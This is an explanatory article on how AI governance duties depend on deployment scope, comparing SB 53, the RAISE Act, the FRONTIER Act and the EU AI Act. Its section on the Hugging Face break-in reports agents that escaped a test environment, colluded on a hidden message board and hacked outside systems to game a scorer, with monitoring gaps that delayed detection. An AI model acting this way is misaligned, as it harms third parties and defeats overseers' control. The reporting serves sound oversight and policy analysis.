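# Deployment scope and AI governance: how duties change from internal use to mass-market release

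## What deployment scope means and which duties can depend on it

Deployment scope means who can use an AI model and how many people that is. Companies seldom release a new model to everyone at once. Employees use it first, and a few outside firms or researchers may follow. The public usually gets access last, through an app, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software call the model, or by downloading the weights, the learned parameters that make the model work. Lawmakers and the companies themselves have attached duties to various stages of this process. A developer may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect the weights from theft or tell an authority about serious incidents. Which duties apply can depend on deployment scope, but also on what the model can do and how large its developer is.

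### Four stages

Internal deployment is the narrowest stage, in which the developer uses a model only within its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because the model already performs useful tasks, such as writing the company's code. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues).

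Limited release means giving access only to outside users whom the developer has chosen or vetted. For example, a company whose model is good at finding security flaws might give major software providers access so that they can fix their products, while keeping the model from the public. Meta lists this option in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a policy on catastrophic risks that it revised in April 2026.

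In a wide release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. For example, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can get the weights of Meta's Llama models from Meta's websites and from public platforms such as Hugging Face.

A mass-market release is a wide release with enough users to reach a user threshold set by law or affect society as a whole. ChatGPT is the clearest example. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, the company said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

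The four stages organise many different rules, and no single law contains them all. The rules differ even on internal use. Of those that Kwon and Casper compared, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use, while a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provides for enforcement only once a system is made available to outsiders. The EU's AI Act covers some internal use, but its Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model from the duties on models when it is used in certain purely internal processes, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains.

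Writers also use the terms differently. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts use inside the laboratory as "deployment" but reserves "release" for use outside it. By that usage, Mythos Preview was deployed for six weeks before its release. Other writers use the two words interchangeably, so anyone checking a classification should first look at how the relevant rule defines them.

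A model can also skip a stage or change stage without its developer's consent. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can return a hosted model to a narrower stage by closing the service, but this is nearly impossible once strangers have copies of the weights.

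### Where graded scales come from

The idea that access comes in degrees is older than the current laws. OpenAI applied it in 2019, when it released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in four sizes over nine months. The 355-million-parameter version came out in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied the risks.

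*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, based on systems that developers publicised from 2018 to 2022. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can access any part of the system, as was the case with Google's image model Imagen. The second level is gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2. With hosted access, as with the image generator Midjourney, people can do little more than send requests to a service on the developer's servers. Cloud or API access lets outside programmers build on the model and sometimes adjust it. A downloadable model comes with its weights, and a fully open one comes with everything, including the training data. As access becomes more open, outside research and audits become easier, but misuse becomes harder to control.

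Solaiman treated the choice between public and gated access separately from the six levels. A developer can make a hosted, API or downloadable model public, or select who may use it. This choice, more than the six levels, determines whether a release is limited or wide. Gating is more dependable for hosted models than for downloadable ones, because a developer can cut off a hosted model's user, while a researcher who has downloaded the weights can pass them to a colleague.

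The gradient sorts systems by access and has no separate scale for capability. Later the same year, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) combined the two in a grid. It is a voluntary framework from Partnership on AI, which brings together AI companies, civil-society groups and academics. One side of the grid has three types of model: specialised models with a narrow purpose, such as music generators; more advanced models, including ordinary chatbots; and frontier models, which go well beyond the current state of the art. The other side has four types of release: closed development, research release, restricted access through an API or hosted service, and open access to the weights. The combination of model type and release type determines which of the 22 guidelines apply to a developer.

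Partnership on AI's stated principle is that the recommendations grow with both capability and availability. The lists follow it only roughly:

- A frontier model in closed development gets eight guidelines, among them scanning for new risks, internal safety evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- The same model behind a restricted interface gets all 22. Many of the 14 additions concern people outside the company: Partnership on AI asks for external evaluation, public reporting, instructions for firms that build on the model, monitoring after launch and incident reports.
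- A specialised model with open weights gets ten, two more than the frontier model that stays in-house, although the practices under each heading are lighter.
- A frontier model with open weights gets no list. Partnership on AI advises its developer to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access instead.

The square for the most capable and most widely available models is therefore empty, and the number of guidelines is a poor measure of a release's risk.

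Companies have since written similar scales into their own procedures. Meta defines five types of deployment. Internal deployment is for Meta personnel only, and limited deployment gives a final version of the model to vetted outside parties. In a controlled deployment, a small percentage of a product's users get the model before it becomes generally available, for instance in a trial that compares two versions. In a closed release, Meta puts the model widely into its products but keeps the weights private, and in an open release it publishes the weights.

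Meta's procedures depend on the type of deployment. It promises to publish a preparedness report, with its risk assessment and safeguards, for each closed or open release of a frontier model. If a model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta will make a preliminary assessment before a controlled deployment. For in-house use, it plans to make regular assessments and give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". When testing a model for closed release, Meta considers attackers who can only send requests to it. For an open release, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model.

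The table maps the three scales onto the four stages. The last row holds the categories that belong to no single stage.

| Stage | Solaiman | Partnership on AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Fully closed | Closed development | Internal deployment |
| Limited release | Hosted, API or downloadable access, if gated | Closed development with outside testers; restricted access for chosen customers | Limited deployment |
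| Wide release | Hosted, API or downloadable access, if public; fully open | Restricted access open to all comers; open access | Closed release; open release |
| Mass-market release | No separate level | No separate type | No separate type |
| No single stage | Gradual or staged release | Research release | Controlled deployment |

### Where the scales do not fit

The word "restricted" is the most likely to mislead. Partnership on AI applies it to any model that people can reach only through the provider's interface, which limits what users can do with the model but not necessarily who can use it. ChatGPT therefore has restricted access, as does a pilot for ten vetted hospitals.

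Meta's controlled deployment falls between limited and wide release. The users are ordinary, unvetted customers, but members of the public cannot join on request. The group can also be large, since one per cent of a service with 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people. Meta adds to the confusion in its announcement of the framework by referring to "controlled API access", which is a way of reaching a model and need not involve a trial on a percentage of users.

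A staged release moves a system through several levels of access, so a "staged" classification needs a date. Solaiman classified systems by their original release, so GPT-2 is listed as staged, though today it would count as downloadable.

The larger problem is that none of the three scales measures the number of users. Openness of weights is a separate dimension from the number of users, though both seem to measure how widely a model has spread. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model's availability (whether its developer has released it) and its accessibility (whether people have the money, skill and equipment to use it). By their figures, anyone could download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its series, but running it on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. ChatGPT's weights are closed,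 but using it takes only a browser, so a closed model can have a billion users while a very open one has few direct users.

Some proposals therefore treat openness as a separate scale. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* sets out tiers of open-weight release, in which developers would open a model further as they demonstrated its safety. Such a rule would work the same way however many people downloaded the weights.

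### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force. Rules for AI models use four kinds:

- A change in who has access, such as the first outside customer or the publication of the weights.
- A user count, which a service meets when it passes a set number of users, usually within one territory and over a set period.
- The model's capability, which a rule can test directly or estimate from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training.
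- The developer's size, in revenue or spending, which can make a duty apply to one company and spare another with a similar model.

Only the first two depend on deployment scope. Because a developer decides when to give outsiders access, it can complete its paperwork beforehand. Its user count, however, can pass a threshold without any new action by the company, so someone has to monitor the count.

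A model's capabilities can trigger duties even at the narrowest deployment scope. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies, that models at the "Critical" level of its risk policy will need additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI deploys them externally.

Many rules combine triggers. Meta promises a preparedness report only if a model has a closed or open release, which is a matter of access, and is also a frontier model. Meta counts a model as frontier if it is likely to be unusually capable in a dangerous area or if its training took at least 10^26 operations. Meta can therefore release a weaker model to everyone, or use a stronger one only internally, without such a report. New tools that materially raise a released model's abilities in a dangerous area call for a new report, even if the deployment scope has not changed.

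### Why scope could matter

Some harms plausibly grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a tiny share of conversations, more conversations will mean more people hurt. A larger public also includes more people who want to use the model for fraud or worse. Solaiman argued in 2023 that more open and more widely deployed systems are likely to reach more people and so have a higher chance of causing harm. In the later paper, Solaiman and colleagues add that benefits also spread with access, and that growth affects a company's ability to spot misuse and intervene.

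Both papers argue the point without measuring it, and the data needed to measure it are poor. Partnership on AI studied how 13 model providers document the impacts of their models. Smith (2026) writes in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that more is known than ever about how people use these models, but that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown.

Other harms can occur without an outside user. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run in-house versions of a model that comply with any request. Companies may also let these versions change code or start training other models on company servers, which no public chatbot could do. An employee could misuse such a system or set it up carelessly. Meta expects chemical, biological and cyber catastrophes to come more often from adversaries who use a closed or open-weight deployment, but it thinks that loss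 of control, in which people can no longer direct a system or shut it down, may be about as likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. Meta bases this judgement on imagined scenarios and describes this part of its threat modelling as nascent.

Scope also affects how soon outsiders learn about a model's problems. Once a model is public, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

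## Deciding whether a model counts as released

Many duties start when a developer releases a model, so the developer has to know which event counts as the release. American laws mostly call it deployment and define it by outside access. The EU's AI Act uses two terms, "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and the second can include a provider's own use. A model that only employees use may therefore not count as deployed in California but, on one reading of the AI Act, already be on the market in Europe.

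### Outside access in American law

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer deploys one by making it "available to a third party", who can then use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Access does not count if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under this definition, a model is deployed when it has a limited or wide release, not when its developer uses it internally.

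The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same definition and exclusion. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, also has both in its text of 22 July 2026, except that the access must be in interstate or foreign commerce. Lawmakers have since revised that bill, so the definitions in the current version may differ.

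The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which still needs to be compared with the signed act, also excludes access given mainly for "researching" the model. This could matter to a university group that studies how a model works without testing it for the developer. New York instead exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. That exemption relieves the university of duties, but it does not change the classification of a company that gives the university access.

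Of the three state laws, only California's is in force so far. New York's governor signed the RAISE amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois act, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

For a model above the compute threshold, the shared definition leads to this procedure:

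1. Identify the exact version. A public chatbot and an in-house variant without its safeguards need separate answers, even if they share a name.
2. List everyone outside the developing company who can reach that version, including those who reach it through another product.
3. Establish what each of them can do with it. Someone who only watches employees demonstrate the model has no access to it.
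4. Establish why each of them has access, and set aside those whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.
5. If anyone is left, the developer has deployed the model, and the date of deployment is the day the first of them got access.

A model with even one outside user counts as deployed. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require payment, so a free pilot for ten vetted hospitals is as much a deployment as a public app.

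The fourth step needs the most judgement. A security firm that tests a model for two weeks and reports to the developer is evaluating it. If the firm keeps its login and starts checking clients' code with the model, the primary purpose has probably changed, even though nobody has granted new access. Beta programmes are even harder to judge because the customers try out the model and send comments, but most of them want to get work done with it. None of the four texts explains how to weigh two purposes. A developer that wants to rely on the exclusion would benefit from a written test plan, an end date and a ban on using the model for ordinary business.

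The third step can also be difficult, because none of the texts defines "third party". All four define an affiliate, broadly as a company under common control with the developer, but they use the term to add up a group's revenue or spending, not to define deployment. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, which suggests that it is a third party. But a law that treats the group as one business when measuring its size might also do so when determining who has access. The FRONTIER Act's July text describes affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that the developer owns directly does not literally fit the definition.

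A new version of a model can restart the procedure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Both leave it to each large developer to describe, in its published framework, how it decides that a modification is substantial. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as a new fine-tuning option or the publication of the weights. Under that bill, a developer can therefore "modify" a model by widening access to it, without changing its parameters. Retraining a model without changing its deployment fits the definition less well, though the bill would have the Commerce Department write more detailed criteria within 180 days.

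### Custody and use as alternatives

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA) has a different test. Kwon and Casper quote its definition of deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". An API clearly meets this test because customers get access from outside, even though the weights stay on the developer's servers. The test is harder to apply to a third-party evaluator who works on the developer's premises and machines, since the model has arguably stayed in the developer's custody. The quoted words contain no exception for evaluation, so giving an evaluator remote access would seem to count as deployment.

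A drafter who wants to include in-house use can write it into the definition. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly defines deploying as using a foundation model or making it foreseeably available to third parties. Under that definition, a model could count as deployed when its developer first uses it. This closes the gap for in-house models, but developers run a model constantly while building it, so the drafter would have to separate use from development. A test based on availability to third parties largely avoids that problem. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research.

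### The European test, step by step

The AI Act regulates AI systems, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. Most of the uncertainty about in-house use comes from this division. Classification under the Act has four steps.

1. Check whether the provider has placed the system or model on the market. Article 3 defines this as first making it available in the Union, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. A limited release to a few European customers is enough.
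2. If it has not, check whether the provider has put a system into service. This means supplying the system for first use in the Union, either to another organisation or "for own use". The definition covers systems and does not mention general-purpose models.
3. If the system contains the provider's own general-purpose model, apply Recital 97. Once the system is on the market or in service, the model counts as placed on the market too. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
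4. Check the research exclusions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that come before placing on the market or putting into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also applies after a system or model has gone into service, if the provider developed it and uses it "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models help mainly with the first step. They give examples of placing a model on the market, such as offering it through an API, as a public download or within an app. They are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), published after the guidelines, still treats the question of in-house models as open.

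### Does own use bring a model under the AI Act?

Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published that summary with a legal memorandum by Pistillo. Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal deployment, and finds four ways to reach this result in Article 2(1), which defines whom the Act applies to:

- A developer that makes a system available for its own use in the Union has put it into service.
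- A developer that uses a system in its own business in the Union has arguably supplied it for use on the Union market.
- A developer or its staff may be in the Union and use the system there, which would make the developer a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system.
- A developer outside the Union may run the system abroad and pass its output to staff in the Union.

The own-use argument is the strongest, because the Act's definition includes the phrase "for own use". A company's use of its own tool is harder to describe as supply on a market. All four arguments also require some link to the Union, so none applies if a Californian company runs a model only in California and nobody uses the output in Europe. It is less clear whether any applies when the model writes code in California and the company then sells the finished product in Europe.

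Pistillo reads the research exclusions narrowly. On this view, Article 2(8) protects work only until the company deploys the system, even internally. Article 2(6) still protects a deployed system, but only if science was the sole purpose of both its training and its deployment. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo contrasts it with the "product-oriented" research mentioned in Recital 25 and borrows from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research is done under controlled conditions on a laboratory scale. Models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault could qualify, as could a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. A model that speeds up work on the company's next commercial model would not. Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might also include science on a far larger scale, comparable to particle physics at CERN.

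The main difficulty is that Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing on the market. A company could therefore accept that its in-house coding agent is a system put into service, but deny that it has any duties for the model inside. That would be a large exception, because the duties on frontier developers in Chapter V of the Act, such as model evaluation and incident reporting, apply to general-purpose models.

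Pistillo answers with Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once the system it is built into is in service. Frontier companies rarely use a model on its own. They build it into a system by giving it tools, permissions and connections to other software. Kwon and Casper similarly argue that most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company would be covered.

This answer is plausible but has two weaknesses. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not itself binding. Recital 97 also contains an exception for internal processes, so a company could cite it to argue for the opposite result. The result would then depend on whether a coding agent is "essential" to a product. An agent that writes most of the code for a public chatbot probably is, but one that summarises meetings for staff probably is not.

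Opponents of broad coverage can also point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap that may let unreleased models escape the duties. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), however, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

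There has been little time for a test case. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Open questions include whether Recital 97 can bring an in-house model under duties that Article 2(1)(a) does not clearly impose, what makes an internal process essential, and where scientific research ends. Until the AI Office or a court settles them, it is more accurate for a compliance file to list a model that does operational work in the Union as "probably covered" than as "covered".

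### Five boundary cases

The table applies the tests to cases where it is unclear whether a model counts as released. The second column covers SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act's July text, which all share the third-party test.

| Case | Third-party test | AIREA's custody test | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Not deployed, if evaluation is the main purpose | Probably deployed with remote access; unclear on the developer's premises | Probably not released before launch, under Article 2(8), unless the test takes place in real-world conditions |
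| Contractors and affiliates | Not deployed for those who mainly build or test the model; otherwise unclear | Unclear: depends on how far custody extends | Probably covered when they use a system for business in the Union |
| Model unseen inside the company's public product | Deployed if users' requests reach it; unclear if it only works in the background | Same as the third-party test | Model counts as placed on the market, under Recital 97 |
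| Model used only to train its successor | Not deployed | Not deployed | Disputed |
| In-house agent that acts on other people's computers | Not deployed | Probably not deployed | Disputed, but probably covered if the agent does operational work in the Union |

For contractors, the purpose of access matters more than the contract. A contractor who looks for flaws in a model is evaluating it, so the exclusion applies. A firm that uses the model to handle the developer's payroll is not helping to develop it. The developer might argue that the firm's staff work under its direction and are therefore not third parties, but the laws do not settle this. This point matters less in Europe, where a developer that supplies a system to a separate company may have put it into service or placed it on the market. If the contractor counts as part of the developer's own operation, the own-use argument applies.

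When someone types a question into a search box and a hidden model writes the answer, that person is using the model, whatever name appears on the screen. It is less clear that people are using a model that only works in the background. Kwon and Casper mention Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to read every post and watch every video on a social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. Grok is also available to the public, but if a company kept such a model for this task alone, users would feel its effects without being able to send it a request, and it is doubtful that the company would have made the model "available" to them. The answer is clearer under the AI Act, because the model is an essential part of a system that the company offers to the public.

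A model used only to train its successor is not available to outsiders, so American law does not treat it as deployed. The successor needs its own classification. SB 53 counts the compute used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so if the successor is a further-trained version of the same model, the earlier compute counts towards its total. If the successor is a new model that learned from the older one's outputs, SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to add the older model's compute.

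In Europe, this is the hardest of the five cases to bring under the Act. On Pistillo's reading, this training work would be product-oriented and so would not qualify for the scientific exclusion. The company could reply that the older model is itself a development tool that has never reached the market. If the model only generates or scores training examples in bulk, the company could also argue that it has not built the model into a system.

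An agent used only inside a company can affect outsiders without its model being legally released. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Andrš reports that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. The owner of a computer that an agent enters cannot use, copy or modify the agent's model, so the developer has not deployed it under the third-party test. In Europe a company could call such activity pre-release testing, but Article 2(8) of the AI Act does not protect tests in real-world conditions. If an agent escapes from a simulated environment, it is unclear which kind of test it was in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

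Theft of the weights does not fit any of the definitions of release either, because they all describe something the developer does, such as making a model available or supplying it. Even if the thief distributes the model, the developer has not deployed it, although the theft can trigger other duties.

### How classification goes wrong

The most serious error is to miss a change in how a model is used that nobody decided to make. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move gradually from experiments to operational reliance, with no single moment that clearly counts as deployment. Suppose a research team tries a new model on bug reports for a week in January. The results are good, so the team leaves it running. In February an engineer gives it permission to change code, and by April the company cannot ship its weekly update without it, although the model is still officially an experiment.

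Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer should review its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively in-house. If nobody makes a decision, nothing prompts the review. Neither law defines extensive use, so the company also cannot look up when it should have acted. In Europe, the company may lose the protection of Article 2(8) between January and April, and it will struggle to prove afterwards when that happened. Article 2(6) will not protect it either, because fixing a commercial product's bugs is not a purely scientific purpose.

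The FRONTIER Act's July text removes part of the problem. Developers are expected to review the results of their assessments before deciding whether to "internally utilize" a model, without the word "extensively". But the review still depends on someone recognising that a decision is due.

Developers can reduce the risk by recording how a model is used instead of waiting for decisions about it. Kwon and Casper suggest that a definition of extensive use might measure how long and how much staff use the model, how deeply it is integrated into other systems, and how far people rely on its outputs. A company could log the first day a team outside research uses the model, the first time the model gets permission to change live systems, and the first routine task that would stop without it. After each entry, a named person would have to decide again whether the model counts as released. A reviewer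 could also compare the log with account permissions and computing bills, which are harder to relabel as research.

Small changes to a model can also make its classification out of date. A company may retrain an in-house model every day and judge each change immaterial, even though after two months the model can do much more than the version the company assessed. Teams also adapt copies of in-house models for different tasks. If a classification names only the model family, it may describe a version that nobody uses any more, so classifications should record the version, its tools and permissions, and the date.

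Other errors come from relying on a summary of a law instead of its text, or from applying the law to the wrong company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the RAISE Act as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. The Act's wording is broader and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, even in part. A model that runs only for employees in a New York office is therefore covered, although the developer has not deployed it. The law firm also notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A bank that puts another company's model into its app does not have to publish a frontier developer's transparency report, however many customers use the app.

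## What developers owe for models used only in-house

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give large frontier developers duties for models that only their own staff use, even though neither law counts such models as deployed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which its signatories follow to meet the AI Act's requirements, also includes duties for these models. These duties are mainly to plan, assess and report. None of the three requires a company to seek permission before its employees start using a model.

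### Why in-house use carries its own risks

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes three dangers that do not depend on a release. Someone inside the company could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, or a thief could steal the weights from a server even if nobody is using the model. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, but argues that developers should also test earlier, forecast a model's abilities before training it, and protect it throughout development.

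An in-house version of a model can be riskier than the public version. Kwon and Casper point out that, besides removing safeguards and granting wider permissions, companies may let employees rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. One system can then control which others run, with little human supervision, and together they may behave in ways that nobody saw when testing each one alone. Customers who use a model through an API get much more limited access, and the developer logs what they do.

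A company has some reason to relax its safeguards in-house, because it knows who its users are, controls the computers and can withdraw access at once. This argument is stronger for employees who ask a model questions than for agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out a task, sometimes for days and without anyone following their work.

The most consequential in-house use may be AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude", and cite OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If models do much of this work, choices that no outsider sees will affect which products the public gets and when.

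### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while the company was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of comparable scale, also took part with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report from the same day, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It did not intend to release the model, and only a few staff used it.

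The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and searched for ways to cheat instead. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Their assumptions about the scorer were wrong, and OpenAI reports that the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents that came across the message board declined to take part.

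The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud service. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents' unauthorized activity before the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI secured the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed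 it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were probably responsible.

OpenAI left out some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It also had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it used elsewhere, to these tests. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. These findings are good evidence that ordinary safeguards would have helped in July, but weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran both checks.

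In late July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and locked down its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the company also faces a class action in San Francisco alleging that the break-in violated a California computer fraud law.

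METR's investigation was independent, but within limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had so many records to analyze that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

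The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped test environments to cheat. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

However, the break-in is not a clear example of internal deployment, because the agents were taking a test rather than doing the company's work. A rule that takes effect when employees start using a model for ordinary work might have come too late.

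### What California and New York require

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stood in January 2026 and found nearly identical provisions on internal use. New York has since amended its act, so anyone preparing a filing there should work from the amended text. A large frontier developer meets the duties in this order:

1. It publishes a framework on its website that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The developer reviews the framework every year and publishes any material change within 30 days.
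2. It reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to use a frontier model "extensively" in-house.
3. Every quarter it sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
4. It reports critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report must say whether the incident was associated with internal use.

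The public sees only the framework, because a transparency report on a specific model is not due until someone outside the company gets access to the model.

New York also requires large developers to register, even if they never release a model. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a company must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. California has no register but does more for employees who notice problems. SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates on the company's investigation. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board might not qualify.

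The incident deadlines also depend on when a company is considered to know about an incident. Assuming the Hugging Face break-in was reportable and the period ran from discovery, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August if OpenAI discovered the break-in on 20 July, when it connected it to its models. If the alert on 27 June counted as discovery, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, before the attack began, and California's 12 July, while the attack was under way.

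The choice between these dates depends on whether the early signs already amounted to an incident and whether the on-call team's knowledge counted as the company's. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response. A company can make such questions easier to answer by recording who assessed each alert, what they concluded and whom they told.

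### What the EU Code of Practice asks before a model reaches the market

The Code applies only to models that the AI Act covers, and whether the Act covers a company's own use is unsettled. For the most capable covered models, signatories agree to assess and reduce large-scale risks throughout the model's life, including during development, before it goes on the market.

Under the Code, signatories reassess a model when it changes, such as when it gets more computing power for training or running, or access to more tools. This suits in-house models better than a fixed date, because they can change at any time. But the signatory largely decides whether a change matters. It has to act when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. Signatories also define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so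 a company could rate its own offices low-risk and apply lighter safeguards there.

Before a model is on the market, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, which the Code calls a high-level description of the company's processes. The detailed report on the model, including its evaluation results, is due only when the company places the model on the market. Companies must report serious incidents at any stage, so regulators should hear about a serious cybersecurity breach even if the model involved never goes on sale. Until such a report arrives, regulators could have the company's general policy but no information about the model.

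If an in-house model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, its developer seems to owe the detailed report for it too, but Kwon and Casper treat the framework as the primary document for internal systems. A signatory that accepts the broad reading of the Act but has not written the report should be ready to explain why.

### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to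 receive the reports.

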